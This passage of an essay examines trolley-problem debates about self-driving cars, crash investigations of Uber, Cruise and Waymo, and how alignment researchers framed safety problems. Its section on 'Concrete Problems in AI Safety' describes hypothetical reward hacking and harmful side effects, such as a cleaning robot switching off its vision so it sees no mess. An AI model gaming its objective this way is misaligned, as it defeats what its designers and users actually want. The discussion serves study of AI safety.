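| The car loses what another sensor detects from here | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

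The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if seeing the light is worth more than that. If it plans to turn right at the junction, moving adds a penalty of 50 for interfering with the turn. The ethical judgments are in the column of magnitudes, where hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as colliding with an oncoming vehicle. Goodall liked the method because investigators could trace a decision afterwards and because it always recommends an action. He contrasted it with ranked rules that tell a car to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car following those rules might speed up for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding another vehicle when it could have braked and accepted a much milder crash.

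Heather Roff made a broader version of the complaint in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), written for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Roff began with the mathematics that she expected self-driving cars to use. A car, unlike a chess program, has only partial information about its surroundings. Its sensors can't detect what is behind a parked van, and they have limited range and report with a delay. Engineers model this situation as a partially observed Markov decision process. Because the true state of the road is never certain, the car maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state the road might be in, and revises it after every observation. A policy gives an action for each belief, and the best policy earns the most reward over time, with distant rewards counting for less.

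An invented example shows how this differs from throwing a switch:

1. A car approaches a woman at the kerb and puts the chance that she will step out at 20 per cent.
2. She turns her head towards the road. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who are about to cross do this, and 20 per cent of people who are not. The car's belief that she will step out rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 43 per cent.
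3. The car slows down a little. This costs a second or two if she stays where she is, makes a collision less harmful if she doesn't, and gives the car time for another look.
4. She steps back from the kerb, so the car lowers its estimate and speeds up again.

A car that drives like this makes many small choices before any crash becomes unavoidable. Most of its chances to protect the woman come in those early choices, which a trolley case leaves out because it begins when a crash is already unavoidable.

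Roff also argued that a system that learns from reward can't discover the right answer to a dilemma by itself, because it needs a great many examples and somebody has to mark the good outcomes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. Nobody would train cars by letting them hit people, and even in simulation the programmers would first have to know whom the car should hit, which philosophers have not settled. She suggested that the trolley problem might be an "unsolvable distraction" from questions such as how safe these cars have to be. This second argument applies only to cars that learn to drive from reward, while the point about early choices applies to any car.

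Keeling replied that risk changes less than the critics supposed. The standard theory of decisions under risk uses much the same sum as Goodall's, with the moral value of each outcome in place of its severity. Driving makes the outcomes uncertain, but someone still has to say what makes one outcome morally better than another, and trolley cases are meant to help answer that question. Roff did not really dispute that somebody must choose the objectives, but she thought trolley cases were a poor guide to them. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, added that philosophers can write uncertainty into a thought experiment, for example by giving the switch an 80 per cent chance of working.

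The reply works only if people can judge the value of an outcome without knowing how likely it was. Goodall gave a reason to doubt this. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million, but nobody consults that figure when miners are trapped underground. He suggested that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. If he is right, a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people is not morally the same as the certain death of one person, and a survey about certain deaths gives the wrong weights for ordinary driving. Trolley cases could still help show which features of an action matter, but not how much they matter when the danger is small.

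### Half a metre from a cyclist

The Moral Machine's developers offered a different defence in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019), arguing that the real dilemma is statistical. A car's small manoeuvres shift a little risk from one road user to another, and across a whole fleet those risks add up to deaths. A bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, so fitting one changes who gets hurt even though nobody chooses a victim.

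Goodall had found a similar case in another Google patent. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and moves towards the small car because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, small cars would have slightly more crashes and trucks slightly fewer, and none of the drivers would have agreed to the change.

Suppose that a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist while another car is coming the other way. If it stays in the middle of its lane, it has a 3 in 100 million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the oncoming car. If it moves half a metre away from the cyclist, the first risk falls to 1 in 100 million and the second rises to 2 in 100 million. On average, a crash with the cyclist kills 0.2 people and a crash with the oncoming car kills 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show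 what happens when a fleet makes 10 billion such passes:

| | Stays in the middle | Moves half a metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes with cyclists | 300 | 100 |
| Cyclists killed | 60 | 20 |
| Crashes with oncoming cars | 100 | 200 |
| People in cars killed | 30 | 60 |
| All deaths | 90 | 80 |

Moving over saves 40 cyclists and kills 30 more people in cars. A company that wants the fewest deaths will program its cars to move over, while one that puts its passengers first may keep its cars in the middle, even though ten more people die overall. Nobody faces a trolley case in any single pass, and a passenger would never notice the difference in the car's position.

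The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, which we can assume removes both risks. Moving over causes 80 deaths in 10 billion passes, which at $9.4 million each comes to about 7.5 cents a pass. The Department of Transportation values a person's travel time at $13.30 an hour, so 7.5 cents is worth about 20 seconds. By these official American values, a car with one person in it should wait if the lane will clear within about 20 seconds and overtake otherwise. The choice of how long to wait sets a price on the cyclist's safety, though many drivers would call it a question of manners.

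Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* discusses the opposite move, in which the car shifts closer to a single cyclist to lower the risk of hitting a car with four people inside. Sebastian Krügel and a colleague at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt call cases of this kind a "continuous trolley problem", because the car can take any position in the lane, not just one of two. These cases raise old questions again, including whether the number of people at risk should decide the matter and whether people who bring a dangerous machine onto the road should bear more of its risk.

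Bonnefon and colleagues' reply is therefore a good defence of the subject. It is a weaker defence of the Moral Machine, whose users never chose between small risks. Some later research has moved away from the Moral Machine's format. *Goodness behind a wheel*, for example, studies moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations.

### A driving test instead

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Censi and colleagues proposed testing whether cars show common sense in ordinary traffic instead of studying the dilemma. De Freitas's new co-authors included Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who had calculated how far a car must drive to prove that it is safe. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles* lists the proposal's six criteria: a car's driving should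 be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Uniform driving treats similar situations alike, and explainable driving makes sense to people as a story of cause and effect.

The researchers did not expect every situation to have one right answer. They described a ranking of priorities, perhaps with safety first, the rules of the road second and the flow of traffic third. A car also has to determine when to break a lower-ranked rule and by how much, for example to get around the fallen branch Patrick Lin had described.

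Examiners could observe much of this on a road or a test track, whereas they can't observe how a car would weigh the lives of executives against those of homeless people. But the criteria don't determine who should be safe. In the example with the cyclist, a car in either position might pass as safe, predictable and comfortable, and whoever decides what counts as reasonable would have to choose between 60 dead cyclists and 20.

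### An algorithm as a policy

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argued in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that it is a mistake to ask what one car should do, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone might choose to spare a child over a pensioner in one emergency, but if every car followed that rule, children could run about a supermarket car park without fear, while old people would risk their lives by going shopping. A rule that cars must always avoid people in the road, even by mounting the pavement, would give everyone a reason to walk in the road. A rule that spares only people who cross legally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

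Jaques found that looking at rules this way often leads to a better question, which is how to keep cars from encountering people they can't stop for. A city could build more crossings, clear the sightlines around them and put up guardrails. For the cases that remained, she thought leaving the outcome to chance might be fairer than deciding in advance who gets hurt.

Her car park example proves less than it seems to. Old people would be in constant danger there only if cars constantly had to choose between them and children, and the first complaint against the dilemma was that this almost never happens. A rule that applies once in a billion miles wouldn't keep people away from a car park, though those it ranks last might still feel insulted. The argument is much stronger for rules that apply all day. Himmelreich preferred mundane examples of this kind, such as how hard a car should brake as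 it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might step out, a setting that affects every pedestrian in the city.

Himmelreich also held that the question is political because people will go on disagreeing about moral principles. Society therefore needs a compromise it can accept, but a trolley case only elicits one person's verdict. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* raises the related worry that philosophers can ignore the criminal law when they test a principle, but a company that puts cars on the streets of San Francisco or Guangzhou cannot.

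Keeling answered that public acceptance may be necessary but not enough. If a vote produced an immoral rule, there would still be a reason to reject it. He also noted that the public accepts laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. Both points are right, but they count mainly against letting a vote settle the matter. As Nyholm notes, Himmelreich had in mind something closer to public deliberation, in which people with different principles look for rules they can all accept. That deliberation would include moral arguments, some of which could use trolley cases.

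Nassim JafariNaimi, whose criticism Nyholm also reports, objected that the dilemma reduces ethics to counting, whereas in real situations people face "a deep sense of uncertainty", their own position matters, and the consequences go well beyond the immediate outcome. The objection fits much of the car debate but not the philosophy behind it, since Foot and Thomson used their cases to argue that counting is not enough. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White went back to those early papers to help distinguish people who are involved in a danger from people who are not, a distinction the German commission had used without defining.

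Nyholm had changed his emphasis by 2023. In 2016 he and Jilles Smids had argued, in one of the first sceptical articles, that the trolley literature leaves out risk and sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen later added that the people in trolley cases are equally innocent, while in traffic one person's recklessness has often caused the danger. Nyholm still accepted these differences in 2023, but he thought that philosophers should keep the comparison as one method among several, though not all of them had to work on it, since a field can divide its labour. He argued that the comparison helps either directly, because some of the distinctions carry over, or indirectly, because listing the differences shows what matters in a real crash.

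The indirect benefit is real but small. People learn something from correcting almost any faulty comparison, but that does not make it a good use of their time. The direct benefit matters more, and Keeling's motorcyclist is a better example of it than anything on the Moral Machine.

### Whether the publicity did harm

The most serious accusation was that the dilemma would lead to deaths. The philosophers Heidi Furey and Scott Hill made it against the Moral Machine in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (2020). They argued that the project had misled the public into thinking that a moral car and a car people would buy are different things. In their view, it used only cases in which saving the most lives looks right.

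They supplied some of the missing cases. Most people think a parent may let a trolley kill five strangers if the only alternative is to divert it into the parent's own four children. Most would also object to a car that steers into a passenger wearing a seat belt, who will probably survive, to spare one who isn't. If morality does not always demand the fewest deaths, a car can protect its passengers and still be moral. Because the public has seen only the misleading cases, it becomes needlessly wary of self-driving cars, and people die in ordinary crashes while adoption is delayed.

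Furey and Hill held the project largely responsible for the social dilemma, but Bonnefon and colleagues had found the gap between approving of a car and buying it in surveys they ran in 2015, before the project's website existed. Furey and Hill's example of the children also gives their argument too little support. A parent has a special duty to a child, but a manufacturer has no such duty to a passenger, and a regulator owes as much to the pedestrian as to the passenger.

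The rest of the accusation, that the dilemma caused fear and delay, is a factual claim. Furey and Hill had little evidence for it beyond the project's high ranking in Google searches. To test it, researchers would have to compare people who had encountered the dilemma with similar people who had not, then check whether any difference in attitude affected what they bought or what their governments allowed.

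The closest thing to such a test is a November 2021 survey of 406 people, reported in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023). Participants rated, from 0 to 1, how likely they were to use self-driving cars described in six ways. The average fell from 0.62 to 0.38 when the description turned from technical abilities to crashes. It rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when the next description turned to the benefits and compared the crashes with those of human drivers. Attitudes to the cars evidently changed easily. But the order of the descriptions was fixed, and every participant had already judged eight dilemmas, so the survey can't show how the dilemmas affected attitudes. The drop also followed information about crashes, which newspapers would have reported even without the trolley problem.

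### Looking for crowding-out

To be a distraction, the dilemma had to draw attention away from something else. It clearly drew a lot of public attention. Nyholm lists headlines from 2015 to 2019, from the *Washington Post* on the "creepy trolley problem" to a trade magazine's report that experts wanted it kept out of policy, and sees a cycle of hype in them. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which potential buyers considered ethical dilemmas the most important issue for self-driving cars. Martinho and colleagues found that academic articles on these cars often mentioned the trolley problem too.

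None of this shows that anyone neglected reliability as a result. Without trolleys to write about, philosophers would probably have written about something else in philosophy rather than worked on making cars reliable. Evidence of neglect would be a funder that chose a project on dilemmas over one on reliability, a company that moved working hours, test scenarios or training data from ordinary driving to crash choices, or a safety rule that came late or never because regulators were busy with the dilemma.

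The limited evidence suggests that little money was spent on the dilemma. The two Future of Life Institute grants most closely tied to it were a small part of a programme that also paid for work on reliability. The US National Science Foundation supported Furey and Hill's article, so some of the money spent on the dilemma went to its critics.

Basl and Behrends explained how the dilemma could do harm inside a company. They imagined two programmers arguing over which examples to train a car on. One wants half the examples to be unavoidable crashes, because it is so important to get those right. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. Even if trolley cases persuade both programmers that they should save as many lives as possible, the way to do that may be to leave crash dilemmas out of the training. The car might then hit five people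 instead of one in a very rare case but still save more lives overall.

This is a good reason not to train cars on trolley cases, but Basl and Behrends offered it as a thought experiment and did not report that any company had trained cars this way. Martinho and colleagues found no discussion of such dilemmas in the company reports they read, which suggests that companies were not doing so.

Regulators spent time on the dilemma, especially in Germany. But the German commission also wanted self-driving cars to be licensed only if they did less harm than human drivers, so the dilemma did not stop it from considering reliability. In the United States, NHTSA dropped its question about ethics after a year.

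## What crashes and driving records showed, 2018 to 2026

A self-driving car had already killed a pedestrian when De Freitas and colleagues circulated their doubts about the dilemma in 2019. Investigators have since reconstructed that crash and others, and one company's driverless cars have covered enough miles to compare their record with that of human drivers. These records make it possible to test claims that both sides had supported mostly with invented cases.

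### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own self-driving software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, drew on the car's records to reconstruct its last seconds. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

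| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
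| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turns the wheel |

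The car detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, early enough to stop. At 44 mph, it needed about 28 metres with the hardest braking the software allowed. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for objects of that class, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers.

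Uber had also decided what the car should do in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for unusually hard or sudden braking. To avoid violent stops for hazards that did not exist, the software would delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though hard braking would make the impact less severe. The car was about 21 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had immediately used the hardest braking Uber allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

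This was the kind of decision rule NHTSA had warned about in 2016, one that could have serious ethical consequences even if nobody intended them. It reduced the risk of needless hard stops by increasing the risk to anyone in the road. The worry about hard stops had some basis, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although NTSB did not attribute those crashes to sudden braking. But the rule made sense only if the operator was watching the road.

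The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The Volvo's own emergency braking could not help because Uber's system switched it off. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

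The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

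Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept an object's past positions when the software reclassified it, and accounted for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. None of these changes required Uber to decide whose life mattered more. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. Because Uber had already studied this crash, the result is little evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

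### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent timed the events for an investigation that Cruise (2024) released. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and the car would have had to start braking at that moment to stop in time. It began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

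The car then made a mistake an attentive driver would not have made. It stopped within two seconds, but its software had wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on for about six metres, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. It stopped for good only after a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

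By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff met regulators that day, relying on the full video to show what had happened, but connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings and nobody described the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that afternoon and out of another report ten days after the crash, although it had sent NHTSA the video by then.

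Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. But the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company had admitted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial, but the admission carries more weight than the finding of a firm that Cruise had hired.

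California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision, according to NHTSA. Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a separate $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel assessed Cruise's safety engineering, so Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, used their findings to reconstruct the events and look for safety lessons. Cruise's omission also matters for statistics, because the public safety record of these cars depends largely on what their operators report.

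### Counting nines

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, so that "five nines" means 99.999 per cent. In a 2020 podcast for the Carnegie Council, Russell and Woodson discussed what this implies for driving. Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the 2015 research priorities, imagined a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years. That comes to about 100 million seconds, and the driver could make a serious mistake in any of them. A good professional who makes at most one in all that time has eight nines of reliability per second. With n nines, the average time between serious mistakes is 10ⁿ seconds:

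| Nines | Reliability per second | Eight-hour days between serious mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six | 99.9999% | 35 |
| Seven | 99.99999% | 347 |
| Eight | 99.999999% | 3,472, or about ten years |
| Nine | 99.9999999% | 34,722, or about 95 years |

A car with six nines of reliability (99.9999%) would make a serious mistake about every five weeks. It would get through a full day's demonstration without a serious mistake about 97 times in 100, so a successful demonstration proves very little. Russell thought people would expect nine nines, ten times better than a professional driver, before accepting the technology. In 2020 he judged that even the leading companies were approaching this level only in easy conditions, such as good weather, daylight and well-marked roads.

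### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has since published the most detailed driving record. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of March. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers in the same areas:

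| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. These figures include injuries as well as deaths, but so far they show no sign of Patrick Lin's trade-off, in which fewer people die overall but more cyclists do.

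The same rates can be expressed as nines of reliability per second. If the cars average 15 mph, an assumed but plausible speed for city traffic, a million miles takes 240 million seconds. Human drivers then have an injury crash about every 64 million seconds, or a little under eight nines, and Waymo has one about every 360 million seconds, or between eight and nine nines. For serious injuries, human drivers have about nine nines and Waymo has more than ten. The number of nines depends heavily on what counts as a mistake, and these figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

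Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates, and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street where Waymo operates. Because crashes are more frequent in some parts of a city than others, they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a company's fleet with the first rate would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

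NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate. They applied no correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human drivers look better than they were.

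More importantly, the comparison leaves out motorways, includes hardly any snow, and can't adjust for the time of day. It also has no separate result for deaths, because Waymo has not driven far enough to produce a reliable one. Waymo's total mileage in June 2026 was still short of Bryant Walker Smith's threshold of 300 million miles.

The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined the effect of older cars in a study of 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test and closer to the "careful and competent" standard in British law. Waymo compares its cars' collision avoidance with that of such a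 driver, but nobody knows how many miles these people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate.

Other companies' figures don't allow a similar comparison. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's data, human drivers would injure one or two pedestrians over that distance, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Cruise's cars were more or less safe. For Tesla, the available numbers count investigations into software that a human driver must supervise. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported 46 special federal crash investigations in a decade, more than a dozen of them into fatal crashes. These counts don't give a crash rate because they don't include the miles driven.

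### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between two stationary vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner, causing minor injuries. NTSB had not determined the cause of the collision when it published the report in March.

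Several of the worst crashes that summer began, like Cruise's, with a human driver hitting someone:

- In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and sent the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist was seriously injured, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.
- In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and ran into Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* lists a serious injury to the pedestrian and alleged injuries to two Waymo passengers.
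- In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, as police said in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes cars stranded at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without a crash. In March 2026, as The Verge reported, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A delay like that could cause a death without raising the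 company's crash rate.

Tesla's self-driving software probably didn't cause the company's most publicised crash of 2026. In June a Tesla went through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Condon reported. In September NHTSA began investigating the company's new Cybercab. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) notes that the vehicle has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. The investigation concerns the data Tesla used to certify that the vehicle meets safety rules, according to Holt's *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (2026).

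### Whether any car had to choose

None of these crashes involved a self-driving car choosing between victims. In Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica, one person was in danger each time, and the right action was to brake or stay still. In Miami Beach, the car had already stopped. In the closest case to a dilemma in Uber's records, a human test operator took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

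A real driverless dilemma would be hard to miss altogether, because by definition somebody gets hurt, and American operators must report such crashes. People might still not recognise it, because the public knows most of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes only through short summaries, which need not mention that the car could have gone another way. The record therefore supports the critics who called such dilemmas very rare, but it doesn't show that they never happen.

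The crash record supports the objection about uncertainty more strongly. The Moral Machine's users judged cars that could distinguish a doctor from a homeless person. Uber's software could not consistently classify what it detected as a vehicle or a bicycle, and Cruise's lost track of a woman under the car, so an instruction about whom to spare would not have helped either system.

The ethical decisions that mattered came earlier, when Uber's engineers had to decide how many false alarms to tolerate and Cruise's had to decide when a car should move after a collision. The Santa Monica crash raises the question of how fast a car should pass a line of parents' cars outside a school. At 10 mph, the Waymo would have needed about a third of the stopping distance it needed at 17 mph, but driving that slowly would make every passenger on such a street arrive a little later. Choosing the speed is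 a choice about distributing risk, as Goodall and Bonnefon had argued, and it affects every child who might step into the street.

Waymo does not claim that its crash statistics settle how safe is safe enough. Before releasing new software, the company makes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* criticised Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, for saying that society would accept a death caused by a robot. It argued that cities should aim for no road deaths at all, for example by building cycle lanes that cars can't enter. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued that demanding perfect machines causes deaths, since about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

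A city can both build the cycle lanes and license the safer cars, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Slotkin's argument is strong for a system with Waymo's record, but it does not justify putting an unproven system on the road, as Uber did in 2018. Russell asked in the 2020 interview whether it was fair to experiment on the public "without their consent" and kill a few people along the way, even for a technology that might save many more.

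Testing also fails the German ethics commission's condition that a program should lower everyone's risk beforehand. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The people who lived and walked along it carried the risk, while any benefit would come later and go mostly to others. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it took precautions it could have taken from the start, putting two employees in each car and keeping to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph.

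## Why alignment researchers set the dilemma aside, 2016 to 2022

In June 2016, the month the Moral Machine went online, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and none of the five they chose was a moral dilemma. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported one of the six researchers, Paul Christiano, as well as Joshua Greene's article "Our driverless dilemma".

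Alignment researchers mostly defined their own problem in a way that left the dilemma out, and a few later explained why. They rarely argued against it at length.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues studied accidents, which they first described as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from the poor design of a real AI system. They also gave a broader description, in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Both descriptions depend on what the designer intended. If a car hits one pedestrian to save five because its makers decided that it should, that isn't an accident in this sense, even if most people think the makers decided wrongly. Uber's crash in Tempe was an accident in this sense, because nobody at Uber wanted software that discarded a woman's past movements each time it reclassified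 her.

The researchers sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
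| Scalable oversight | Checking what the designers really want costs too much to do often | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, and some of them are dangerous | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

The vase example shows the kind of work they had in mind. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. A more general approach would be to penalise any difference from the room's starting state, but then the robot would also try to stop people from moving things. A better penalty covers only the difference between the result of the robot's plan and what would happen if it did nothing. Someone then has to define "nothing", because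 a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may also do damage. The difficulty is in getting a machine to protect the vase, not in settling a disagreement about values, since everyone in the office wants the vase to survive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions self-driving cars only as an area of rapid progress that might transform transport. Its closing survey of related work lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, but not machine ethics, which had its own item in the 2015 research priorities. The closest thing is a proposal from more than twenty years earlier to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans. Amodei and colleagues avoided relying on superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, so a preoccupation with the far future can't explain why they left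 trolley cases out.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) proposed a narrow definition, in which an AI system is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this intent alignment. His stereotypical example of failure was a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, while people want to flourish.

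Christiano compared an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. Suppose the system goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. He counted this as aligned because the system was trying to get what the operator wanted. Knowing more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant but not more aligned.

He treated ethics the same way. An aligned system can make moral errors, and correcting them is mostly outside the problem as he defined it. He wanted a system that aims to act rightly, and left "figuring out which thing is right" as a separate problem.

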